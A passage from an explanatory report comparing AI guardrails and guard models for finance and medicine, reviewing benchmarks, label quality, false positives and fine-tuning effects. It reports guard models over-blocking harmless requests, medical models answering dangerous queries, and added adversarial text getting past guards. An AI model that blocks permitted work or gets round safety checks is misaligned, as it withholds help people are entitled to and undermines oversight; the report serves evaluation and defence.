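Granite Guardian 3B, from IBM, did best on single requests but far worse when Kang and colleagues gave it each request together with o4-mini's reply. On the requests from the OECD document that o4-mini had agreed to answer, its recall fell from 81.5% to 10.3%. WildGuard's recall fell from 65.7% to 62.3%, and Bedrock's rose from 39.7% to 40.9%. Kang and colleagues conclude that most guardrails do better with conversations, but they base this on code and cybersecurity, and several guardrails did worse in finance.

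The labels may account for part of Granite's drop. A conversation seems to have been labeled harmful whenever its request was, but o4-mini may have given harmless replies to some disguised requests. A guard that judged those replies would have been right to pass them. Even so, a bank that chose Granite for its 86% recall and placed it after the model could get much less protection than it expected.

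The ranking also changed under attack. Kang and colleagues took requests that five of the stronger guards had all caught, then added text designed to change a guard's verdict. In finance, 3.6% of these attacks got past WildGuard, 33.2% got past the guard with GPT-4o, and 84.2% got past the larger version of Granite Guardian. They didn't test the 3B version this way.

### How Kang and colleagues configured the products

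Kang and colleagues say that they kept the default configurations and followed each maker's tutorial or instructions. That description is fairly clear for a guard model such as Llama Guard, because the default prompt contains the list of categories, but it leaves out important details for the hosted services.

Bedrock has no obvious default, because each customer chooses its policies, and the paper doesn't list the ones behind Bedrock's 53% recall. A bank that switched on different policies could get a very different result. The set-up description also omits Azure's severity threshold, but the threshold could hardly have mattered in finance, since none of Azure's four harms concerns money.

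The entry called "LLM Guard" shares its name with Protect AI's open-source library of scanners, but it is more likely GPT-4o instructed to act as a judge. Kang and colleagues describe it only as "LLM Guard with GPT-4o backend" and list it among the services available through commercial APIs. They don't cite Protect AI, name any scanners or give any instructions used with GPT-4o. The entry's recall of 75.6% is therefore not evidence about the library.

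### How much the low scores prove

The makers of the services could fairly object that both studies test for harms they never promised to detect. Microsoft doesn't advertise its four classifiers as a defence against money laundering, so a score of zero reflects their scope rather than their quality. The score is still useful to a bank, which might assume from the name "Content Safety" that the product covers more than it does.

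The products also perform poorly on harms they do cover, which their scope cannot explain. Azure is designed to detect hate, but its F1 in Poly-Guard was only 33.2 on Instagram-style harassment of protected groups. Bloomberg's results for defamation and headline risk show the same weakness in guard models. Adding a check for investment advice is therefore not enough to fix a financial firm's guard, which may also miss some of the general harms in financial text.

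Another objection is that a language model wrote the Poly-Guard examples. The published procedure for finance doesn't include a person checking whether each request breaks its rule. The model was also instructed to write long, detailed requests, while a real customer may type only a few words. Only the malicious requests were disguised, so they differ from the harmless ones in style as well as purpose.

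The harmless finance requests may also be too easy to recognize as harmless. Kang and colleagues made most of the harmless social media examples by changing malicious ones as little as possible, but o4-mini wrote the harmless finance requests separately. Granite Guardian 3B wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests in finance and 53% of harmless posts in the Instagram part. The difference in subject may explain some of that gap, but a bank should expect more false positives from questions that sound suspicious, such as a compliance officer asking how criminals hide money.

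Bloomberg's data avoids some of these problems, because people wrote the questions and checked the labels. But the testers were trying to cause failures, so the results don't show how often real customers would get a bad answer. The 649 business questions written by experts give a better idea of false positives, although the experts knew what the system could answer, so their questions are probably tidier than real traffic.

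Both groups also had an interest in the outcome. Two of the Poly-Guard authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, a guardrail company that helped fund the work. None of the 19 guardrails carries its name, so the authors weren't testing their own product, but the company benefits when existing guardrails look inadequate. Bloomberg builds AI tools for financial firms and has reason to stress that finance needs special treatment. Neither interest accounts for the main result, since the two groups used different data and both found that ShieldGemma's default settings caught almost nothing specific to finance.

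The studies report very different results for Llama Guard 3, however. It flagged 0.2% of ordinary questions at Bloomberg and 47% of harmless requests in Poly-Guard. A firm cannot take either figure as its own false positive rate without knowing which set is more like its customers' questions.

### Products that have changed since the tests

Several of the tested products have newer versions. Bloomberg's study tested Llama Guard only up to version 3, and Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. OpenAI has replaced its older moderation service with one that detects at least some financial crime. As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still described the 2024 version of the newer service. AWS may have replaced the Bedrock models that Kang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model with the same instructions might judge better.

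Microsoft's changes have mostly been to names, and as of December 2025 its default filter still graded the same four harms. A bank that relies on those classifiers should expect them to miss most financial crime.

Researchers have also begun to train guards for this problem. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes models that follow a policy written by the developer.

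Newer versions of Llama Guard didn't always do better on Poly-Guard's finance requests. Recall rose from 13.5% with version 1 to 82.8% with version 2, fell to 49.0% with version 3, and rose to 60.6% with version 4. The false positive rate went from zero to 75%, then fell to 47% and 45%. A bank that upgraded from the first version to the fourth would catch over four times as many of these malicious requests, but would also start blocking nearly half of the harmless ones.

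## Technical jargon, and guards adapted to a field

A general guard may also miss a harmful request because technical terms obscure the harm. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's counted value to allow for risk. With a 20% haircut, bonds worth $1 million count as only $800,000. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking how to make risky assets look safer than they are. A guard trained mostly on the everyday meaning of "haircut" may not flag the question.

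*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that guards need training in a field's vocabulary. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank, trained a guard model, also called ExpGuard, for finance, medicine and law. The alternative is a guard that reads the deployer's written policy with each request, so it doesn't need retraining when the rules change.

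### How the researchers built ExpGuard's data

Choi and colleagues began with about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. They removed the names of people, organisations and countries, then used GPT-4o to discard terms with little connection to harm. Three people then voted on the rest, which left 2,646 terms: 989 from finance, 1,012 from healthcare and 645 from law.

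GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around each term, using its Wikipedia summary as background. The harmless requests were questions made from Wikipedia articles. An older Mistral model wrote answers that complied with the requests, and Google's Gemma 3 wrote refusals.

Three models from different developers then sorted each item into one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the items. They also removed near-duplicates, leaving 22,182 items. With another 36,746 items from general sources, such as real chatbot conversations, the full dataset has 58,928 labelled prompts, many with responses.

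The test set contains 2,275 of the specialised items: 964 from finance, 771 from medicine and 540 from law. Experts checked only the finance items, although Choi and colleagues describe the whole set as annotated by experts. The experts were co-authors who worked at a bank, and they saw the models' label before giving their own. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the medical and legal labels are reliable too. But all three models had chosen the same category for 76% of the finance items and only 50% of the medical ones, so the medical labels needed expert review more.

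The experts marked a finance prompt as unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or a way around the law. The question about buying SPY is safe by that standard. Like the finance part of Poly-Guard, this test therefore covers wrongdoing but not a firm's everyday rules.

### Results by field

Each table cell gives two F1 scores in percent, the first for prompts and the second for responses. The four guards listed just before ExpGuard check only responses.

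| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 / 0.6 | 21.7 / 4.9 | 18.7 / 3.8 | 14.1 / 2.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 / 1.3 | 38.5 / 20.7 | 11.8 / 9.8 | 17.3 / 9.3 |
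| Llama Guard 1 | 66.3 / 58.8 | 41.2 / 23.7 | 65.9 / 44.8 | 59.3 / 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.7 / 81.7 | 72.2 / 71.2 | 74.2 / 68.0 | 75.5 / 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 / 87.6 | 69.1 / 81.9 | 67.5 / 80.4 | 71.1 / 84.2 |
| Aegis Permissive | 73.1 / 81.2 | 62.3 / 57.8 | 75.5 / 76.2 | 70.5 / 73.9 |
| Aegis Defensive | 84.8 / 91.8 | 77.7 / 78.0 | 85.7 / 88.1 | 82.9 / 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 / 82.4 | 81.0 / 62.8 | 88.0 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 77.4 |
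| HarmBench-Llama | – / 66.2 | – / 59.6 | – / 67.7 | – / 64.5 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – / 70.7 | – / 63.0 | – / 70.5 | – / 68.5 |
| BeaverDam | – / 76.9 | – / 59.2 | – / 69.1 | – / 70.3 |
| MD-Judge | – / 84.2 | – / 70.9 | – / 87.6 | – / 81.4 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 / 96.7 | 91.2 / 86.2 | 94.6 / 92.4 | 93.3 / 92.7 |

ExpGuard scored highest in every field. It beat WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on responses, the two gains that Choi and colleagues emphasise. But the strongest rival on responses was Aegis Defensive, which ExpGuard beat by 5.5 points.

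The gain on responses also depends on each guard's threshold. As released, ExpGuard wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless responses and WildGuard 1.1%. When Choi and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1%, both guards caught 64.2% of harmful responses, but WildGuard caught more of the medical ones (47.7%, against 42.7% for ExpGuard). On prompts, ExpGuard kept its lead at that rate, catching 86.2% of harmful prompts against WildGuard's 67.0%.

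Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialised data. Its F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on prompts, close to WildGuard's, but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on responses. The specialised data therefore explains most of the gain on prompts but almost none of the gain on responses. ExpGuard may do well on responses partly because its training data came from the same two models that wrote the test answers.

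General performance did not suffer. Across public safety benchmarks, ExpGuard averaged 85.7% on prompts and 78.5% on responses, while WildGuard averaged 84.2% and 78.8%.

### Would the gain carry over to real users?

The training and test items came from the same pipeline, with about eight items per term. Unless all of a term's items went into the same set, most of the test terms also appeared in training. ExpGuard could also have learned how GPT-4o phrases harmful requests.

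A smaller version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the specialised prompts, higher than any rival guard, but only 77.9% on prompts from public benchmarks, well below WildGuard. Choi and colleagues see its success as a sign of good data. It may also reflect familiarity, since the same pipeline produced the model's training data and the specialised test prompts.

Jargon may also hide less harmful intent than the haircut example suggests. WildGuard caught about three-quarters of the harmful prompts without the special training, and four general guards all classified 61% of the test prompts correctly. Many of the paper's harmful examples contain ordinary words for evading, exploiting or misleading, which the harmless questions lack, so a guard could tell them apart without recognizing the technical term.

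Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found that a detector can identify many violations from ordinary wording. They trained a simple model that only counts words on ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, a medical one, where it scored 0.94 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random violation above a random harmless item. To test the jargon theory better, researchers could write each harmful request twice, once in technical terms and once in plain ones, and compare how often a guard catches each version.

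Some of the labels are also doubtful. One response labelled unsafe advises a user who wants to avoid prosecution to consult a defence lawyer and follow the law.

The best evidence about real users comes from ToxicChat, a public benchmark of messages that people sent to a chatbot. ExpGuard scored 74.7% there and WildGuard 70.7%, but few of those messages involved technical jargon. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may not capture the variety of live queries. They tested only English and no field outside the three used in training. Kang and colleagues found that a guard's performance was fairly consistent within a field but varied between fields, so good performance in finance is weak evidence that a guard will work in, for example, education.

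### Training a guard on one country's rules or on clinical risks

Other researchers have trained guards on rules instead of vocabulary. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derived 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators. For each harmful query, a language model wrote a harmless one with similar wording but the opposite purpose, such as detecting false accounts instead of producing them. This makes it harder for a guard to succeed by reacting to suspicious words. Three financial experts labelled the 1,020 test pairs of queries and responses.

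FinGuard had an F1 of 90.2% on queries, against 74.3% for GPT-5.1, which received the same list of violations. But 73% of the queries were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every query would have scored 84.4%. The responses are a better test because only 31% were unsafe. On responses, FinGuard scored 85.4%, GPT-5.1 64.1% and Llama Guard 3 28.9%.

Dou and colleagues also tested FinGuard on rules from ten policy documents it had not been trained on. Its F1 was 68.4% at first and rose to 93.6% after further training on those documents. All 100 test queries were unsafe, so it caught about 52 of them before the training and 88 after. The test didn't measure how many harmless queries the adapted guard would block.

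*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) compares a guard trained for medicine with general ones on eight sets of text. The largest version of the medical guard averaged an F1 of 86.5%, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 53.8%. The medical guard's lead over strong general models was much smaller. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5%, higher than the guard's smaller versions. No model exceeded 60.5% on drug interactions, the subject of the patient's question about ibuprofen and her blood thinner.

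### Guards that read a supplied policy

A guard trained on a fixed list can have trouble with new rules, as Bloomberg found when it added financial categories to the prompts. Developers of newer guards therefore vary the policy during training. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one method, in which the same text appears with an edited policy and a label recalculated to match. The same message can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the guard can't succeed by memorising which messages are bad.

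Mistral's Shieldstral is a recent example. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, Eisele (2026) explains that each request contains a description of the application, a yes-or-no question and the text to judge. A broker could state that its chatbot gives no investment advice, ask whether the answer recommends buying or selling a security, and attach the draft answer about SPY.

Shieldstral replies with one word, "yes" or "no". The application also reads the log probability of each word, z, and converts the two into a score:

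score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the log probabilities are −0.2 for "yes" and −1.7 for "no", the score is 0.82. The broker sets the threshold for blocking an answer. The maker recommends one policy question per call, so ten rules could require ten calls.

Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026), and Mistral offers no hosted version (Mistral, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*). A hospital that ran the model locally would keep patients' messages in-house but would need staff to maintain it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shieldstral* that a small adaptive model can match or beat much larger guards with fixed categories. Their conclusion concerns safety classification in general, so a bank would still have to test how well the model applies securities rules.

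In two studies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a supplied policy, did better than guards with fixed categories but worse than some general models. It averaged 64.8% on the medical sets in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, about ten points above the guards with fixed categories and more than 20 below the largest medically trained guard. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model a fifth the size of gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 74.5%. *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, found that gpt-oss-safeguard with a custom policy did much better than a guard with fixed categories, and that general models acting as judges did better still.

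Scores also fall when a guard is tested on policies from another source. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a guard for policies of 1 to 100 rules. It judged 89.3% of cases correctly on their own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, the test that Hoover and colleagues released with DynaGuard. Hoover and colleagues also found that Qwen3, a general model without their training, became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

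### When the verdict ignores the rule

A guard can receive a policy and still base its verdict on the text alone. Suppose two brokers have opposite rules about recommendations and price forecasts:

| Policy | Answer recommends buying SPY | Answer forecasts SPY's price |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A forbids recommendations and allows forecasts | Violation | Allowed |
| Broker B forbids forecasts and allows recommendations | Allowed | Violation |

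A guard that ignores the policy gives each answer the same verdict at both brokers, so it is right in two of the four cases. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. Every fast detector they tested had this weakness, which they call rule blindness, and only step-by-step reasoning avoided it. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 were bound to fail because they never received the rule.

A guard can score well on ordinary tests without applying the policies it was given. On DynaBench, a word-counting model with no access to the policies had an AUROC of 0.98.

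*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) found the same weakness by deleting only the rule that a message violated, which made the message acceptable. DynaGuard changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for a small general model and 82% when that model reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although their content was unchanged.

Li and colleagues designed a guard, LPG, to fix this without the delay of written reasoning. It reasons through internal calculations and then names the rule that the text violates. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning. When Sadhu and colleagues tested LPG, it cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with a permissive one. A compliance officer who saw the correct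 citation in a log could easily conclude that the guard had applied the rule.

A guard can also miss a small change to a rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard with two outputs, one for compliance and one for safety. When researchers shortened the limit for keeping data from 90 to 30 days, the compliance output still approved all six actions that now broke the rule. The safety output flagged all six, but it also flagged six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which both limits allowed.

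### Choosing between the two routes

A field-trained guard suits harms that are much the same at every firm and change slowly, such as money laundering or falsified medical records. It is small enough to run on every message, and training it can take little compute. ExpGuard's training took about three hours on four data-centre graphics cards. Getting good examples and expert labels for the right country and language is harder. FinGuard learned Chinese rules from Chinese text, so a US broker could reuse the method but not the model.

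A supplied policy suits rules that differ between firms or change often, such as whether a chatbot may recommend a fund. Hospitals have local rules too, and in the Texas study, written instructions helped the best model find PHI that only staff would recognise. For these rules, the evidence favours a model that reasons before it answers, though it is slower. A broker could limit the delay by sending the slower model only answers that mention investments and using a faster guard to check everything else.

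Before relying on such a model, the broker should run each test answer twice, once with the relevant rule and once without it. If the verdict stays the same, the rule has no effect on it. The test should also include harmless answers that use the same technical terms, or a guard could pass by flagging every mention of a security.

Neither approach is good enough yet for the patient who asks about ibuprofen and her blood thinner. The hospital would do better to look up the two medicines in a drug-interaction database and use the guard as an additional check.

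## Medical models behind general guardrails

Further training on medical text can weaken a model's refusals, so the model answers dangerous questions more often unless a guardrail stops them. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both the models and the guardrails with a benchmark called MedHarm.

MedHarm contains 1,100 dangerous medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories, including poisoning, overdose, harm to pregnant women, and chemical or biological weapons. Language models drafted the queries, and experts with a medical background removed implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% of the queries are framed as clinical or forensic work, so a filter that relies on suspicious words would miss many of them.

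The main measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of queries that receive any unsafe medical content, even if it is partial or hedged. A stricter measure, the actionable harm rate, counts only concrete guidance that someone could follow to cause harm.

### Medical training and unsafe answers

The main results cover 15 models: four general open, seven medical and four commercial hosted. The table shows the medical models and two general models for comparison.

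| Model | Trained from | Unsafe responses (%) | Actionable harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 18.6 |
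| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| Med-V1-L3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 61.8 | 53.5 |
| JSL-Med-Sft-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 62.7 | 57.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 59.7% of the queries before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and to 1.6% afterward. UltraMedical, a medical model built on the trained version, gave unsafe responses to 61.2%, so on this test its medical training undid practically all the benefit of Meta's safety training. Medical training doesn't have to cause such a large loss, since another medical version of the same model had a rate of only 4.8%.

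The Llama-based Aloe model is harder to classify. Li and colleagues count it as a success for medical training because its developers started from the raw Llama-3.1-8B and cut the unsafe rate from 59.7% to 23.9%. They credit the safety examples in its medical training data. But a hospital choosing between finished models would compare Aloe with Meta's own finished version, and Aloe's unsafe rate is about 15 times as high.

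The four hosted models' rates of unsafe responses ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 to 8.7% for Grok 4.3. These averages can hide a severe weakness in one category. Grok 4.3 responded unsafely to 75.5% of the queries about chemical and biological weapons, and about 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe responses were in this category.

A language model judged whether each response was unsafe. The judge was GPT-5 according to the main text but GPT-5-mini according to the appendix. It agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 200 responses. Errors on that scale cannot explain a rise from 1.6% to 61.2%, but they could account for much of the difference between 1.6% and 4.8%. The researchers also limited some fine-tuned models to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, instead of the usual 512. They don't name those models, whose unsafe rates might have been higher with a higher limit.

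### Why further training can weaken refusals

A model learns to refuse through training, and later training adjusts the same internal weights. Medical training data typically pairs questions with direct, specific answers and includes few refusals, so the model may learn to answer anything that sounds clinical. Li and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens medical response patterns more than it strengthens refusals. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models that also read images, describes the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting of the original safety training.

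The loss can go undetected in tests of medical knowledge. In an experiment from *SafeTune* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a public set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The model also began answering requests about making illegal substances, a topic unrelated to the consultations. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on harmless medical exam questions can also reduce refusals.

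Small choices in the training data may explain why some medical models lose much more safety than others. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that reformatting the answers in a dataset could improve or worsen safety. Role-play also affected safety, perhaps because a model cast as a doctor in the examples may stop behaving like the assistant that learned to refuse. Either effect could have contributed to the difference between 61.2% and 4.8%, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two models' training data.

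Other tests of matched models showed similar losses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), the medical version of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. A guardrail that looks for harmful content would probably miss that kind of error.

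The evidence is mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave harmful commands to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They found no significant overall difference in safety between 14 medical models and their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer, including the UltraMedical ones. This does not necessarily contradict MedHarm, because every Llama model in the robot test violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases, which left few refusals for medical training to erase. A hospital therefore has to test its chosen model on the kind of request it will receive.

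Developers can repair some of the damage. In the *SafeTune* experiment, a mild correction to the weights raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% and left the exam score at 50.0%. The same correction at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

A guardrail's misses do more harm when the model behind it has become less likely to refuse. Suppose a guardrail lets through a random 20 of 1,000 dangerous queries. At the rates in MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would probably answer none of the 20 unsafely, while UltraMedical would answer about 12 unsafely.

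### What the four guardrails caught

Li and colleagues ran each guardrail on the 1,100 dangerous queries and on 1,000 benign clinical questions. They report conflicting figures for several results, so the table gives both versions, in percent.

| Guardrail | Dangerous queries caught, as stated | Caught, according to the paper's own count | False positive rate, main text | False positive rate, appendix |
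|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6 | 98.6 (1,085) | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5 | 94.9 (1,044) | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 96.6 (1,063) | 3.8 | Not given |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 46.0 | 46.0 (506) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The largest discrepancy between the main text and the appendix affects the choice of guardrail. In the main text, ShieldGemma blocks more benign questions than Granite Guardian. If the appendix is right, ShieldGemma has the lowest false positive rate of the three guard models and catches almost as much as Llama Guard.

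In both versions, the guard models caught nearly everything and OpenAI's endpoint caught less than half. The guard models did much better here than general guard models did on financial rules, probably because poisoning, suicide and weapons are closer to the harms on their standard lists. OpenAI's list also includes violence and self-harm, but Li and colleagues suspect that its endpoint missed the danger in many queries because they were framed professionally. They used the endpoint's yes-or-no flag, so a hospital that set its own lower threshold on the scores might catch more.

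OpenAI's low false positive rate is still useful, however. In the first section's example, a hospital's chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. At the rates in the main text, Llama Guard would stop 49 of the 50 and block about 736 harmless requests. OpenAI's endpoint would stop 23 and wrongly block about 20. If the hospital had staff to review blocked messages, they could handle OpenAI's shorter list far more easily, but 27 dangerous requests would reach the model.

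The false positive rates could be quite different on real patients' questions, because the benign questions came from MedQA, which is drawn from the US medical licensing exam. Exam questions use formal language, while a patient may write a single anxious sentence about tablets she has already taken. The patient who asks about ibuprofen and her blood thinner is asking about a dangerous combination of medicines, which is one of MedHarm's ten categories. Testing on exam questions doesn't show whether a guardrail would distinguish her from someone who wants to cause harm.

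Even the content of the benign set is uncertain. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked questions are short queries about intensive care, palliative care and toxicology, and don't look like exam questions.

### The same models behind a guardrail

The appendix reports results for three of the guardrails when they filtered queries before they reached a model. It covers only two medical models, Med-V1 and OpenBioLLM, but not UltraMedical. Each cell gives the unsafe response rate and then a score called safe helpfulness, both in percent.

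| Model | No guardrail | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | OpenAI's endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 / 96.2 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 / 81.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 | 18.5 / 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9 / 65.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 22.9 / 33.2 |
| Med-V1-L3B (medical) | 11.0 / 85.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 9.9 / 41.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 61.8 / 37.6 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 | 34.0 / 19.7 |

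On this test, Llama Guard made OpenBioLLM, the least safe medical model, about as safe as the safest general model. It cut OpenBioLLM's unsafe response rate from 61.8% to 0.1%, or from about 680 responses to one.

Despite its 46.0% detection rate, OpenAI's endpoint removed none of Llama's unsafe responses and only about a tenth of Qwen's and Med-V1's. Apparently, these models would have safely handled most of the queries it blocked. OpenBioLLM seldom refused, so the endpoint removed 45% of its unsafe responses. A developer can't estimate the benefit of a guardrail by multiplying its miss rate by the model's unsafe response rate, since the guardrail and the model may fail on the same queries. For Qwen, that calculation gives an unsafe rate of 11.2%, but the actual rate was 18.5%.

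Safe helpfulness measures whether a response withholds the dangerous details while giving useful, clinically appropriate guidance. A good response might explain a general safety principle and tell the user to contact a doctor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually did this and scored 96.2%, but its score fell to 1.3% with Llama Guard in front.

The fall comes almost entirely from the scoring, which gives a blocked query zero because the stock refusal contains no guidance. Llama Guard let through 15 of the 1,100 queries, or 1.4%, and 1.4% of 96.2 is about 1.3. The other 1,085 queries never reached the model, which was no less helpful than before. The score therefore depends on the stock message as much as on the guardrail, and a hospital could raise the score by writing a better message.

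By the same arithmetic, if ShieldGemma had let through 56 queries, as the count of 1,044 implies, Llama's safe helpfulness would probably have been nearer 5% than 1.3%. The stated detection rate of 98.5% is therefore more likely to be right than the count.

The separate score for refusal quality also seems to be a poor measure of how well a system treats a patient. By the paper's definition, a refusal without reasons gets only half marks, yet the systems behind Llama Guard scored at least 99.8%, so the stock refusal apparently received nearly full marks.

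For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the guardrail prevented about 16 unsafe responses but replaced more than a thousand mostly helpful ones with a stock refusal. The case for blocking is much stronger with OpenBioLLM, because its responses were far more often unsafe and less often helpful.

### Two checks from mental health

Two other studies tested some of the same guardrails on messages about mental health crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis. Two clinicians checked the labels. OpenAI's endpoint caught 41.9% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, close to its results on MedHarm. An NVIDIA guard model caught 75.9% and wrongly flagged 24.4%.

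OpenAI's recall ranged from 9.7% to 91.6% depending on the type of crisis. The types included neglect, psychosis and eating disorders, some of which OpenAI's categories don't cover. On a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, which those categories do cover, it caught 88.2% but wrongly flagged 10.1%, so its high precision on MedHarm may not carry over to harmless messages about distressing subjects.

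Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, tested the company's own filter. It caught 99.0% of crises in their simulated messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest. On the second set, it wrongly flagged 14.1% of the messages that weren't crises. They recommend that people review its alerts.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 1B, the small model that MedHarm also tested, on conversations between a chatbot and psychologists playing patients. Other psychologists labelled 1,134 messages, about 42 of which signalled a risk of harm. When set to catch 90% of those, Llama Guard 3 1B also flagged 71.3% of the safe messages, while the larger 8B version flagged 6.6%.

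The small guard's good results on MedHarm may therefore reflect an easy comparison, because dangerous queries and exam questions differ in both subject and style. In therapy, safe patients and patients in danger often talk about the same painful things. The two tests also gave the guard different instructions, and 42 risky messages is a small sample. Still, a hospital should be wary of assuming that the 7.4% false positive rate would hold for distressed patients.

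Farinhas and colleagues are mostly from Sword Health, which offers its own guard. Their larger guard flagged 3.1% of safe messages at the same recall, a modest improvement on Llama Guard 3 8B.

### Sending people to help instead of blocking them

A coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious software without offering further help. Farinhas and colleagues argue that in mental health, refusing to continue can be a safety failure, because it may cut someone off from support or make them less willing to disclose problems. The same concern applies to a patient who asks what happens after an overdose because she has just taken one.

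A guardrail can do more than block messages. According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a mental health chatbot called Ash has a separate classifier that screens for suicide risk. When the system confirms a risk, it displays a banner with crisis services and a direct way to reach a person. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, describes three responses: continue normally, show resources and continue, or, only in high-risk situations, block with a fixed message.

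Another option is to have the main model write a safer answer. When the guard in the *MindGuard* study flags a message, the software adds an instruction for the model to respond to the danger. The researchers tested this in 725 simulated conversations. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the share in which it missed the crisis and carried on as usual fell from 25.1% without the guard to 7.6% with the smaller version of the guard. The share in which it engaged with harmful content in a dangerous way fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. But GLM-4.6 also labelled the guard's training data and judged the results, so the guard may have learned the same criteria for a crisis that the judge applied.

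This approach depends on a model that can follow the added instruction. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their robot test, including several medical models. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one medical model, MedGemma 4B, refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A specific instruction about a crisis might work better than this generic reminder, but a model that no longer refuses harmful requests is a poor choice for writing the safe answer.

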